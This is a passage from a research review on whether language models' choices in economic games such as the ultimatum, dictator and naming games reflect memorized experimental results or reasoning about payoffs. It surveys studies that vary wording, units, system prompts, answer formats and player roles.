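Gemma 3 made the same mistake but offered almost nothing, explaining, "I'm betting you'll accept something rather than nothing." It was actually risking nothing, since it would have kept the whole pot if the offer had been refused. Its reason resembles what theory predicts for the ultimatum game, while Phi 4's resembles what experiments found. A selfish offer can therefore be a recitation, just as an equal split can. But a tester who looked only at Gemma 3's offers would miss the mistake, because offering nothing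 is also the selfish choice under the real rules.

However, the misplaced reason may not have produced Phi 4's offer. Cook and colleagues also ran the game without asking for a rationale, which changed Phi 4's average offer by only 0.3% of the pot, well within the margin of error. Either the same mistaken association influenced the offer even when Phi 4 didn't write about it, or Phi 4 would have offered about that much anyway and the research on acceptance was only a respectable justification.

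Araujo and Uhlig relied on the same kind of evidence when they dismissed copying as an explanation of their models' ultimatum offers. Later in the same paper they warn that a model's rationale doesn't reliably show what produced its offer, and their examples support the warning. Some rationales described the ultimatum game as "zero-sum", although both players lose if the responder refuses. Some recommended tit-for-tat, a strategy for repeated games, in a game with one round. Many still cited fairness even as the models moved away from equal splits when the stakes or the opponent changed.

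Araujo and Uhlig also define copying narrowly, as repeating what people did in experiments. The rationale generated by GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, was that a rational responder accepts any positive amount, so offering 1% maximizes the return. This is the standard textbook solution, which the model could have either derived or reproduced from its training data. The plain ultimatum game can't be used to tell which happened, because a selfish player who expects a selfish opponent would reach the same solution from the payoffs alone. The offers ranged from almost nothing to well above half, which is better evidence than the rationales against simple copying of human results.

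Models' descriptions of themselves can also conflict with their choices. In Gao and colleagues' study, GPT-4's stated reason for requesting 19 shekels was that it disliked losses. In another version of the game, every request below 20 carries the same fixed cost, so a player who dislikes losses can request less without risking any more, but GPT-4's choices did not change. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) compared 24 models' descriptions of themselves with their choices. The models' self-ratings averaged 77.5% of the way up a scale of altruism, but they picked the altruistic option in only 65.6% of forced choices. The two percentages measure different things, so the size of the gap means little, but self-ratings clearly cannot replace observing what models choose.

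A model's stated reasons can't settle whether it recited its answer or decided on the payoffs. A model that recites an equal split may well justify it by fairness, as most texts about equal splits do, and one that decides on the payoffs may cite research because people who rate replies like to see support for an answer. A reason that contradicts the rules of the game, as Phi 4's did, shows that knowledge of another game has entered the reply, but not whether that knowledge changed the number the model gave.

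### Playing less familiar games

If models owe their humanlike answers to memory, their answers should be less humanlike in games they remember less well. Earlier studies found that models reason at least as deeply as people in the beauty contest. Gao and colleagues found much shallower reasoning in the 11–20 game, which the models could not recall. They had eight models play 1,000 times each, and every model except GPT-3.5 mostly asked for 20 or 19. The most common request among Arad and Rubinstein's 108 human players was 17.

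The contrast fits the memory explanation, but two games are a small sample, and the games differ in more than how well known they are. Several models misread the 11–20 rules, and two versions of Claude 3 took the bonus to go to whoever asked for one shekel *more*. A model trained on many explanations of the beauty contest may simply be less likely to misread its rules.

Gao and colleagues then gave models the information they seemed to lack. When GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 could consult Arad and Rubinstein's paper, their requests moved closer to human players' requests but remained significantly different. When the researchers trained GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, on the human players' choices and reasons, its requests became statistically indistinguishable from theirs. This is direct evidence that information about an experiment can change how a model plays it. It doesn't show how often this happens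 when nobody has supplied the paper. Gao and colleagues also think the trained model was only mimicking the data.

They also warned that their results could change as soon as a model memorized the game or their paper about it. In 2026, Bin Tareaf gave the game to four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. Matching the smallest model's choices to the human ones would require moving each choice by 5.7 shekels on average, compared with 0.6 for the largest. Bin Tareaf describes this as an improvement in strategic depth, which may be right, but larger models also memorize more of their training data, and the human results had been public for over a decade by then.

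Researchers can avoid the problem by generating games that nobody has published. Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, filled payoff tables with random numbers. One player chooses a row, the other a column, and the number where they cross is what the row player wins from the column player. The model had to state how often each player should choose each option so that neither could gain by changing. To score an answer, let *A* be the table, *p* the row player's probabilities and *q* the column player's. The error is

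E = [max (Aq) − min (pᵀA)] / [2 × (largest payoff − smallest payoff)].

The numerator is the total the two players could gain if each switched to the best reply to the other's strategy. In matching pennies, the row player wins 1 if two coins match and loses 1 if they don't. If both players choose heads half the time, neither can gain by switching and E is 0. If both always choose heads, the column player can turn a loss of 1 into a win of 1 by switching to tails, so E = 2/4 = 0.5. Nie and colleagues counted a game as solved if the best of four answers had an error below 0.10.

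According to Nie and colleagues, their main model, the small Qwen3.5-9B, answered textbook games perfectly. It solved 34% of fresh games with two options per player, 18% with three and 2% with five. Adding three worked examples to the prompt cut its success rate on the two-option games from 34% to 10%. Nie and colleagues infer that the model looks up the answers to named games and that examples encourage it to match templates instead of calculating. After training on solved games with two or three options, it solved 61% of games with five, so it could learn to approximate the calculation.

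The comparison with textbook games is imperfect because the fresh games required two lists of probabilities in a strict format, whereas a question about the prisoner's dilemma usually calls for a single action. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, produced a readable answer only 8% of the time, which doesn't measure its ability to reason. Division games also differ from these random tables because a dictator has no difficult calculation to perform, so a model could fail every table and still follow a stable fairness rule. But for division games too, success on a famous example is poor evidence of how a model will do on the same task without the famous name.

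### The dispute over the naming game

In 2025, researchers argued over whether one can ever tell a model's own behavior from repetition of its training data. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had reported that groups of models form shared conventions without central direction. They used the naming game, in which a program repeatedly pairs members of a population and each picks a name from a list. In one version, each gains 100 points if the names match and loses 50 if they don't. Each model sees only its own recent rounds. Eventually nearly all the models use the same name, as also happens when people play.

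Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that a population of models would look the same if each model were only reproducing the behavior described in the literature on coordination. They showed the rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked what theory the setup resembled, what the best move was after a match, and how the game would end. Most models identified a coordination game and answered that a player should repeat a successful choice. Fewer predicted that everyone would converge. Barrie and Törnberg doubt that disguising the names would help, because a model could still recognize the structure. They note that a similar problem arises with people, since economics students play closer to the textbook solution than others do.

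Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answered that recognizing a game doesn't prove that a model uses what it knows about it. When asked whether they were playing against one opponent or a population, the models always answered one opponent. Since published naming games nearly always involve populations, the models did not seem to be drawing on that literature. If each pair had kept its first successful name, as the models recommended, different pairs would have settled on different names and the population would not have agreed. Small groups that insisted on a new name could also overturn an established one, which would be odd if the models were reproducing a known game that ends in a fixed convention.

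These arguments make a complete script unlikely, but they can't rule out that background knowledge contributes to each choice. They also have limited relevance to division games. Flint Ashery and colleagues say in their reply that they chose the naming game because no published result dictates which name should win. The ultimatum game has a well-known human result, and they concede that leakage may prevent researchers from testing models with it. In their informal trials in early 2024, most models' explanations cited the existing literature as the basis for their ultimatum choices. Such explanations have the usual weaknesses of stated reasons, but the researchers reported them while arguing against the leakage explanation.

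Bin Tareaf's experiments show that an answer that looks recited from memory can come partly from the layout of the prompt. In six of the 12 models, populations agreed on a name as early as the scoring rule could detect. Where the records survived, every one of the first 20 pairs had matched, always on the first name in the list. Bin Tareaf first interpreted this as retrieval from memory, but every member of the population had seen the ten names in the same order. When each member received its own shuffled list, the same six models still converged, but they needed 75 to 129 interactions instead of 50. All six settled on the same name, wherever it stood in the list. A shared preference for certain names explained part of the agreement, and the rest came from negotiation that the fixed order had hidden.

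### Changing the payoffs of a familiar game

The most direct test for recitation is to change the payoffs so that the published answer becomes a mistake. Bin Tareaf did this in an ultimatum game over 100 points by giving responders 40 points, instead of nothing, for rejecting an offer. A responder who cares only about points should now reject offers below 40 and accept those above, while one who repeats the usual human behavior should still accept anything above about a third of the pot. The two predictions differ only for offers between roughly 30 and 40. When models played both roles, most never made an offer in that range, so Bin Tareaf presented every responder with the same nine offers, from 10 to 50 points, under both sets of rules.

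| Lowest acceptable offer once rejection pays 40 points | Models |
|---|---|
| Moves to 40, as the new payoffs require | 1 |
| Moves part of the way | 2 |
| Moves in the wrong direction | 2 |
| Does not move | 3 |
| Appears for the first time, just above 30 | 1 |
| Never appears | 3 |

Only a small version of DeepSeek's R1 adjusted correctly, and it was the only one of the 12 models whose developer had trained it to reason at length before answering. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer under both sets of rules, even 10 points when it could have had 40. Neither reciting the published results nor following a fairness rule would explain this, because people reject such offers and so would anyone who dislikes inequality. Bin Tareaf's models were all small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, so the failures may not extend to larger ones.

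Qwen3-32B, the model with the new threshold just above 30, rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37. Bin Tareaf considers this the clearest case of a memorized human threshold. But Qwen3-32B had no threshold under the ordinary rules, where a memorized one ought to appear first. A concern for fairness can also explain why it accepted 37, provided that the proposer still gets nothing after a rejection. In the Fehr-Schmidt function with α = β = 0.5, rejecting is then worth 40 − 0.5 × 40 = 20, while accepting is worth 37 − 0.5 × 26 = 24. Accepting 33 is harder to explain by fairness, because it requires a player who minds being ahead more than being behind.

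The same model produced better evidence of recitation in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. In the usual version, people often defect in the last round, when the other player can no longer retaliate. Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that cooperating always earned more, whatever the other player did. Qwen3-32B always cooperated in the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of the final ones. Defecting lowered its score in the tenth round just as it would have in the ninth, so the payoffs can't explain why it defected only at the end, but recitation of the pattern from the standard experiment can.

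## Experiments that change wording, units, answer format and system prompt

Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs of a familiar game but kept its description. Other researchers have kept the payoffs and changed details that give no reason to divide the money differently, such as the phrasing of the question, the abbreviation for a currency or the order of the options. A model whose answer stays the same could still be reciting a memorized one, so testers learn more when the answer changes.

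### Ten wordings of the dictator game

Einwiller and colleagues tested eight models on the dictator game and found that they mostly split the money equally. The researchers wrote ten neutral versions of the game by hand because they doubted that a model's paraphrases would stay neutral. One version asks the model to "distribute" a sum "between you and a participant". Models choose their words partly at random, so the researchers ran each version ten times, for up to 100 answers per model in each condition. They varied the system prompt, the amount and the unit one at a time, with eight settings for each. In the standard setting, the model had $10 and the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant."

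In a November 2025 paper, Einwiller and colleagues found that the models they tested differed widely in how consistent their answers were. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek's V3 stayed close to an equal split. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash kept very different shares when the phrasing, amount or unit changed slightly. xAI's Grok 3 mini also gave erratic answers, as did Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B to a lesser extent. The paper plots these results without giving numbers, so readers can rank the models more reliably than they can estimate how much each one's answers changed.

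The most telling experiment changed only the name of the unit, and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave away far more "BTC" than "Bitcoin". Both names refer to the same currency, so no fairness rule could justify the difference. Simple recitation doesn't explain it either, unless the model associates the two names with different texts.

Most of the other changes of unit and amount were less neutral. The units included liters of water and kilograms of rice, which are necessities, and Yaari and Bar-Hillel's respondents divided goods differently when the story was about needs. People also tend to give a smaller share when the pot is larger, but Gemini 2.0 Flash became more generous. That isn't necessarily inconsistent, since a rich dictator may have good reason to give more. Some amounts had 10 or 20 decimal places, so those prompts tested arithmetic as well as fairness.

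How the researchers turned replies into numbers adds some doubt. Each model answered in free text, then read its own answer and reported how much it had kept and given away. A model that misread its own replies would look erratic even if its decisions were steady. Using the same reader for all eight models would have made the comparison fairer. The researchers also dropped refusals and unusable reports, so some models may have contributed fewer than 100 answers.

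### Long system prompts

Chatbots usually run with a system prompt from their developer, which can be many paragraphs long. Researchers often use a one-line system prompt or none. Einwiller and colleagues compared an empty system prompt and three very short ones with four long prompts written for commercial products (DeepSeek, Claude, Grok and Gemini). Every model received all four long prompts, so most of the long prompts it received were written for a competitor.

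The short prompts made little difference, except to Mixtral. DeepSeek's long prompt made several models much more generous, including Gemini 2.0 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, and Grok's long prompt had a similar effect on those two. Claude's long prompt didn't change any model's answers much, so length alone can't explain the shift. The paper lists DeepSeek V3 and Meta's Llama 3 70B among the models that became more generous, but elsewhere it describes DeepSeek V3 as steady in all settings and Llama as largely unaffected by the system prompt. Only Claude 3 Haiku appears steady throughout.

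The long prompts differ from one another in many sentences, and the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of any of them. Instructions about serving users may lead a model to treat the other participant as a user. Whatever the reason, an equal split under "You are a helpful assistant" doesn't reliably predict what the same model will do inside a product. If the product's system prompt leads the model to give away more than half, a tester who used the short prompt will have underestimated the model's generosity and overestimated its preference for equal splits.

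### Forty rewrites of each game

*Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (Dong, Kunievsky and Evans, June 2026) examines whether a model's choices under some descriptions of a task can be used to predict its choices under another. The study used 40 rewrites of each of seven games and decision tasks, and ChatGPT generated most of the rewrites. In one version of the dictator game the money is a surprise bonus, and in another it is left over from a research project. The study covers four small or older models: GPT-4.1 nano, Gemma 3 12B and two sizes of Llama 3.1. A separate model, GPT-4.1 mini, read all the replies.

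For each description, the researchers fitted a straight line that predicts the model's gift from the pot's size. They compared two sets of predictions for the same description, one from its own line and one from a line fitted to other descriptions. They sorted the predictions into 20 bins, paired each prediction with the choice the model had made, and measured the total variation distance between the two resulting distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

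The average distance was 0.525 for the dictator game and 0.480 for the ultimatum game, compared with 0.052 for a choice between two lotteries. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering raised the distance by 21% in the ultimatum game and by 2% in the dictator game, although it lowered the average across all seven tasks. Fairness came up in the written reasoning for the ultimatum game 89% of the time. Dong and colleagues suggest that reasoning can make a model more sensitive to a story that brings up fairness.

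These large distances don't necessarily mean large differences in dollars. If one line predicts slightly larger gifts than the other, many predictions can land in different bins even though they are close together. The paper also reports the typical size of the prediction error, which shows a smaller effect. In the ultimatum game, using a line from other descriptions made the error only about 4% larger than using the description's own line. A model's choices under a single description evidently varied so much that changing the description added little to the error.

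The rewrites are also looser than Einwiller and colleagues' wordings. In the ultimatum versions, the responder is "a collaborator who was also involved in the work", and the money may be a research grant or an advance for a co-authored book. Those details affect who has a claim to the money, which is a legitimate reason to divide it differently. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a much tighter pair of dictator prompts, which differ mainly in whether the model should "allocate" $100 or "divide" it into a payment for each player.

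Averaging over several wordings makes a result less dependent on any one of them, but it can hide how much the wording matters. In *Sparks of Rationality* (January 2026), Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues gave small open-weight models the dictator and ultimatum games with pots of $5 to $15, using several instruction templates that were meant to be equivalent. The results combine the templates, so they don't show whether answers differed between them. Some ultimatum templates also told the responder to maximize its payoff, which is a direct reason to accept a low offer. Averaging these templates with the others mixes two different tasks.

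### Open answers and multiple choice

A researcher can let a model name any amount or give it a list to choose from. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested whether the answer format matters, using GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Each model played the dictator game and both roles of the ultimatum game. It also played two games that don't involve dividing a fixed sum, a public goods game (in which players contribute to a shared project) and a test of risk-taking. In the standard condition, the dictator had $100 and could name any gift. In the multiple-choice condition, the prompt also listed 21 possible gifts, from $0 to $100 in steps of $5.

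The researchers summarized the results with a sensitivity score, the share of comparisons in which a change to the prompt made a statistically significant difference:

λ(S) = Σ 1{p < 0.05} / (|I| × |M| × |S|).

Here |I| is the number of models, |M| the number of games or tasks and |S| the number of altered prompts. 1{p < 0.05} equals 1 when a comparison with the standard prompt is significant after correcting for the number of tests, and 0 otherwise. For multiple choice, four models, five decisions and one altered prompt gave 20 comparisons. Eleven were significant, so the score was 55%.

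Wang and colleagues also tested personas, which describe a character for the model to adopt. A system prompt might call the model "a helpful elderly assistant" or a mathematician with a list of duties. Fourteen personas changed 35.7% of the decisions, and occupations had more effect than age, gender, education or ethnicity (48.3% against 26.3%). Adding a persona is a less neutral change than adding a list of options, because it can lead a model to predict how somebody else would behave.

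| Change to the prompt | Task | Comparisons | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of options instead of an open answer | Games | 20 | 55.0% |
| Persona | Games | 280 | 35.7% |
| List of options instead of an open answer | Budget tasks | 8 | 50.0% |
| All 25 questions in one message | Budget tasks | 8 | 75.0% |
| Persona | Budget tasks | 112 | 0% |

The budget tasks in the lower rows gave a model 25 consecutive decisions. In the version about other people, it divided 100 points between itself and a stranger, and the number of dollars each of them received per point changed from round to round. Wang and colleagues measured how consistent these choices were, not how generous. Their score is 1 if a single set of preferences could explain all 25 choices and lower if the choices contradict one another.

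Each game contained only one question, so the researchers compared single-turn and multi-turn dialogue only in the budget tasks. When all 25 questions arrived in one message instead of one after another, Llama's consistency in dividing points with a stranger fell from 0.968 to 0.756, and Qwen's fell from 0.994 to 0.889. GPT-4o's rose from 0.994 to 1.000. Llama's large drop and GPT-4o's tiny improvement were both statistically significant, so they count equally toward the sensitivity score. The score therefore measures how often answers change, and it can be high even when the changes are very small.

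The list may also have caused some of the changes in the games. As an ultimatum responder with an open answer, GPT-4o named $1 as the lowest offer it would accept in all 100 runs. The list went from $0 straight to $5, so GPT-4o could not give that answer again. A list with steps of $1 would have avoided this problem. Wang and colleagues recommend open answers partly because multiple-choice questions may also activate a model's memory of similar questions in its training data.

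### The order of the options

Reversing a list is about as neutral as a change can be, since the same divisions remain available. Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, tried this in October 2026 on eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, Google's Gemma 4 31B and Alibaba's Qwen3.5. They used a standard psychological test in which a person chooses six times from nine ways of giving points to themselves and to someone else. If *s* is the average number of points the person keeps and *o* the average they give, the score is an angle:

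angle = arctan[(o − 50) / (s − 50)].

Someone who gives an average of 85 points to themselves and 85 to the other person scores 45°. Someone who gives an average of 100 to themselves and 50 to the other scores 0°. Scores between about 22° and 57° count as cooperative, and scores from −12° to 22° as individualistic.

Reversing the nine options lowered the models' scores on average. Gemma 4 31B and GPT-5.4 Nano, a small version of GPT-5.4, became less generous, while GPT-5.4 became more generous. The models' average scores stayed between 8° and 37°, both among the most common human scores. But the cutoff between the individualistic and cooperative labels is in the middle of that range, so a shift within it can change a model's label.

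Saponara and colleagues also compared a prompt that asked the model to choose as a participant with one that asked it to predict a participant's choice. With the options in their usual order, GPT-5.4 scored as self-interested when it chose and as prosocial when it predicted. Choosing and predicting are different tasks and can properly have different answers, but the difference still matters because researchers sometimes use the two interchangeably. Saponara and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning, so neither result shows how GPT-5.4 would answer after reasoning.

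Reversing a numbered list normally changes both the position and the number of each option, so a model could be favoring early positions or particular numbers. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) can separate such effects because its 12 versions of matching pennies vary both the letters that label the actions and the order in which they appear. It tests statistically whether a single probability of choosing an action fits all 12 versions.

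Without such checks, an order effect can look like a preference. Tak and colleagues offered models a bet with known odds of 50/50 and a bet with unknown odds. Most models strongly preferred the known odds, but a version of the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 7B seemed indifferent because it chose each bet about half the time. It was largely following the order of the options, which the researchers had randomized. A model could likewise average near half in a division game if it picked from a list by position and the researcher shuffled the list.

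### Whether a steady equal split shows a preference

A model that splits equally under every wording may not prefer equality. If Claude 3 Haiku had split equally only because of a phrase in one of the ten versions, its answers to the other nine should have been different. But all ten versions describe the same well-known game, so a model could recite "half" in reply to each of them. The comparison also can't reveal the effect of a cue that appears in every version, such as a request to distribute something between two people. Dong and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit on their own test, where differences between descriptions are evidence that a model responds to something other than the payoffs, but a lack of differences doesn't prove that it is pursuing the right goal.

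GPT-4o's answers show that consistent choices can still be hard to interpret. In Wang and colleagues' standard condition, it gave away exactly $50 in every dictator game, although the prompt's worked example had a dictator giving $40. As a responder, it always accepted offers as low as $1 out of $100. In the Fehr-Schmidt function, giving half requires a β of at least 0.5, while accepting 1% of the pot requires an α of at most about 0.01. Fehr and Schmidt's theory rules out this combination because it requires α to be at least as large as β.

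A model could make both choices by repeating the popular answer to one game and the textbook answer to the other. It could also have a consistent but unusual preference for avoiding taking more than the other player while accepting less, which would fit a model tuned to be helpful.

A high consistency score in the budget tasks has the same weakness, because a model can get one without looking at the exchange rates. Suppose each point is worth 80 cents to the model and 20 cents to the stranger. A model that wants equal payoffs should keep 20 points and give 80, so that each receives $16. A model that always answers "50 points each" would keep $40 and leave the stranger $10. If it gave that answer in all 25 rounds, it would get a perfect consistency score, because its choices would match those of someone who always followed the Nash solution in which both sides get nothing if they fail to agree.

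*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* includes a dictator prompt that would distinguish between some of these possibilities. The model has $100, but the other player receives only 25 cents of each dollar it gives up. Equal payoffs require giving up $80, which leaves both players with $20, so a model that chose $80 could not be reciting "half". A choice of $50 would be ambiguous, because the model might be reciting "half" or following the Nash or the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, both of which still select $50.

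## Experiments that change who owns the money, what the transfer is called and who receives it

Some changes to a game's story leave the payoffs the same but may give a reason to divide the money differently, whereas renaming "Bitcoin" as "BTC" does not. A dictator who is already rich can spare more, the word "steal" suggests that the money belongs to someone else, and a recipient in need has a stronger claim than a millionaire. A model that changes its answer in response to these details may be following a fairness rule that depends on more than the sums, so the direction and size of the change matter as much as whether the answer changed.

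### Money the player already has

People share less money when they have earned it or earned their role in the game. No published study appears to have tested this in models by calling the pot wages in one prompt and a windfall in another. The closest experiment changes how much money the player had before the game began.

*Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) adapts an ultimatum game that Andersen and colleagues ran in villages in northeast India. The villagers' pots ranged from 20 to 20,000 rupees, or about 1.6 to 1,600 hours of local wages, and some villagers had earned an average of 493 rupees in an earlier task. The researchers told the models that they had either 0 or 493 rupees in wealth, and added a larger pot of 200,000 rupees. They also wrote a dictator version, changing as little of the text as they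 could. Ten models each answered every version 150 times.

Andersen and colleagues wrote instructions meant to produce low offers, including the argument that a responder who wants money should accept anything above zero, so the proposer earns most by offering the minimum. Villagers who read these instructions offered 24% of the smallest pot and 12% of the largest, well below the usual 40%.

| Model | Average dictator gift | Average ultimatum offer | Effect of having 493 rupees on ultimatum offers (percentage points) |
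|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 34% | 45% | −4.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22% | 37% | −2.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15% | 25% | −9.1 |
| Opus 4.1 | 3% | 19% | −3.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 4% | −1.4 |
| GPT-4 | 49% | 22% | −14.9 |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 35% | −9.1 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 41% | 37% | −1.3 |
| Kimi K1.5 | 35% | 5% | −14.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 2% | +1.0 |

The first two columns are simple averages over the five pots, and the last comes from a regression. Two of the model names are doubtful, because the identifiers the paper's appendix gives for them belong to GPT-5 and Opus 4.5.

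Nine of the ten models offered less when they had savings, while wealth made no significant difference to the villagers' offers. A rich proposer might sensibly take more risk, since a rejection matters less, but wealth is also a reason to be generous. One example of DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning includes the idea that a proposer with 493 rupees might not care much about a pot of 20 and could offer half.

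The dictator game could help separate these motives, because the recipient cannot reject the split. Polachek and colleagues ran it at both levels of wealth but report the effect of wealth only for the ultimatum game. They also estimate a single wealth effect for all stakes, although 493 rupees is about 25 times the smallest pot and 0.25% of the largest.

The models in the bottom half of the table gave more as dictators than they offered as proposers. Polachek and colleagues interpret this as a failure to tell the games apart. That seems wrong for GPT-4, which gave 49% to a powerless recipient and offered 22% to a responder with a veto, a large difference in the opposite direction from most people's. Someone who thinks of the dictator game as charity and the ultimatum game as bargaining might do the same, although an offer of 22% risks rejection. The instructions may also have contributed,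 since only the ultimatum version contains the argument that the other player should accept anything.

A second version of the ultimatum prompt added the sentence "Respond as if you are human" near the end, although the prompt already opened with almost the same request. Repeating it raised Kimi K1.5's offers by 30 percentage points, Opus 4.1's by 21 and GPT-4's by 15, and lowered Sonnet 4.5's by 7. The repetition affected Kimi K1.5's offers about twice as much as the savings did. Polachek and colleagues conclude that the models were responding to the wording rather than drawing on knowledge of how people behave, since most of the models whose offers rose had already been offering more than the villagers.

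DeepSeek-R1's reasoning also contains clear signs that it recognized the game. The reasoning includes the name "ultimatum game", which appears nowhere in the instructions, and the finding that people often reject offers below 20%. In both examples that Polachek and colleagues print, the offer is 5 rupees out of 20, although the model's most common offer overall was 1 rupee. Using published results in this way differs from reciting them, because a proposer who wants to avoid rejection has to predict what the responder will do. Knowing which offers people reject would be irrelevant in a dictator game, where the recipient cannot reject an offer.

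### The name of the transfer

In Capraro and Vanzo's experiment, the verb on the screen changed how many people let another participant have 50 cents. Capraro and colleagues later asked GPT-4 to predict those results, eight times for each verb. On average, it predicted that 36.8% of people would "boost" the other participant, when 5.0% had done so, and that 55% would choose not to "steal", when the actual figure was 29.5%.

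GPT-4 correctly predicted that "steal" would produce the most generosity but missed the unusually low figure for "boost". Its predictions for the two words differ by a factor of 1.5, whereas the real figures differ by a factor of six. If GPT-4 had memorized the paper's results, its predictions should have been much closer. It probably relied on the ordinary meaning of "steal", and perhaps on a vague memory that wording matters.

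GPT-4's ratings of the same options support this explanation. On Capraro and colleagues' seven-point scale, it rated the selfish option 1.75 points lower under "steal" than under "donate", but the generous option only 0.75 points higher. Most of the change in ratings therefore came from the selfish option.

In both tasks GPT-4 judged how other people would act or feel. No published study appears to have made a model the dictator and varied these six verbs, or to have compared a gift with a donation or a tax. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* has the closest published prompts, a neutral pair using "allocate" and "divide", but its system prompt describes the model as either "generous" or "egoistic". Because of that description, even a large effect of wording would show little about how the model usually behaves.

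Taking has received more attention, though not as a change of wording alone. *Can Machines Think Like Humans?* (Ma, 2024) also changes the available choices. Both players start with the same amount, and the dictator receives an additional sum. In the "give" version, the dictator can pass on any part of that sum. In the "take" version, the dictator can also take money from the recipient. If both start with $100 and the dictator receives another $100, taking $20 leaves the dictator with $220 and the recipient with $80.

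Ma ran 10,000 trials with each of ten models, including GPT-4o and several sizes of Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Phi-3. The take option significantly lowered the average transfer in seven of the ten, as it does with people. But a lower average doesn't show that these models reproduced the most surprising human result, that many people stop giving when they can take. The average would also fall if a model took money in a few trials and gave as usual in the rest. For the eight sets of instructions with a take option that Capraro and colleagues collected, GPT-4 predicted that the average dictator would give money, but the average dictator had taken it.

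Ma kept only the trials in which the model calculated both players' final amounts correctly. That was about 96% of trials for GPT-4o but 5% for the smallest Qwen model, so the finding for that model rests on 535 answers out of 10,000. The filter could also distort the results if models make fewer mistakes with simple transfers, such as nothing or exactly half, which are the two answers that dominate Ma's data.

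### Friends, people in need and millionaires

Ma also varied the relationship between the players. In one version the recipient was a stranger the dictator would never meet, in another a stranger the dictator would meet after the game, and in the third a friend. Compared with the first version, eight of the ten models gave significantly more to a stranger they would meet, and six gave significantly more to a friend. GPT-4o responded to the future meeting but not to the friendship.

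Most people would accept friendship as a reason to give more. A future meeting is a weaker reason, since it adds little to the recipient's claim and mainly exposes the dictator to embarrassment. A language model will not meet the recipient, but Ma gave every model a human character with an age, an income, an occupation and a personality type. The answers may therefore be predictions of how such a person would behave, and they are poor evidence of how a model would divide money without a character.

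In *Prompting Fairness*, Henry (2024) tested whether a recipient's wealth matters. GPT-3.5 Turbo played 101 rounds with $100, sometimes as the dictator and sometimes as the recipient. In the last 40 rounds it played either a rancher or a human resources executive with two children to care for, and the recipient was either in need or a millionaire.

| Character | Recipient in need (10 rounds) | Millionaire (10 rounds) |
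|---|---|---|
| Executive | $50 every time | Less than $50 in 6 rounds |
| Rancher | More than $50 in 2 rounds | Less than $50 in 8 rounds |

These changes are easy to defend, since someone who wants to reduce inequality of wealth has good reason to give a millionaire less. As the rancher, the model once gave a needy recipient all $100. Its explanations are harder to accept. As the executive, it gave $50 in every round but reported each time that the recipient's need had affected its decision. It often gave millionaires less, yet reported that their wealth had made no difference.

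Henry concludes that the model has a strong sense of fairness and may be averse to inequality. The experiment is too small to support much of that. Each combination had only ten rounds, and the prompts included the history of earlier rounds, so one unusual gift could influence the next. The model gave exactly $50 in 56 of its 70 rounds as dictator. It divided the money equally in all 30 rounds without a character, which is as consistent with recitation as with a sense of fairness.

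### Playing for itself or advising a person

The most systematic evidence on who plays comes from Araujo and Uhlig. In their ultimatum game, the model either proposes a split on its own behalf or advises a person on what to propose, and the responder is either a person or another AI model. They combined these roles with four pots, from $10 to $10,000, and put the resulting 16 versions to six models at least 50 times each.

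| Model | Average offer | Change when advising a person | Change when the responder is a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | −10.2 | +6.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | no significant change | −23.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 33.1% | −12.8 | +27.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | −71.6 | no significant change |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | no significant change | +6.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | −5.3 | +12.9 |

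The changes are in percentage points of the pot, adjusted for pot size. The averages combine very different offers. Llama 3.3 70B's average of 44% is similar to an ordinary human offer, but the model offered nearly everything when it played for itself and about a fifth or less when it advised a person.

The 72-point drop could come from the change of role or from a change in wording, and the design cannot separate the two. Money has no use to a model, so it gives up nothing by handing over the pot, whereas a user who asks for advice presumably wants to keep some. A user would surely approve of the model treating the two cases differently. But Araujo and Uhlig's advice prompts also begin "I need your help with an economic problem", while the others don't mention economics. That phrase could lower offers by itself by bringing textbooks to mind.

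Araujo and Uhlig argue that these shifts are predictable once one knows the players and the stakes. They measure this by R², the share of the variation in offers that an equation accounts for. For the DeepSeek model, a small relative of DeepSeek-R1, the size of the pot alone gives an R² of 0.09. Adding the type of each player raises it to 0.73. Letting the effect of one player's type depend on the other's brings it to 0.77, and letting the effect of the pot depend on both brings it to 0.94. The last equation is

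offer = 54 − 16s − 44P − 4R + 16sP + 16sR + 43.4PR − 17.2sPR.

In the equation, *s* is 0 for a $10 pot and rises by 1 each time the pot grows tenfold. *P* is 1 if the model is advising a person and 0 if it plays for itself, and *R* is 1 if the responder is a person and 0 if it is an AI. The calculated offers follow a much simpler pattern than the equation suggests.

| Proposer | Responder | Offer from $10 | Offer from $10,000 |
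|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Another AI | 54% | 6% |
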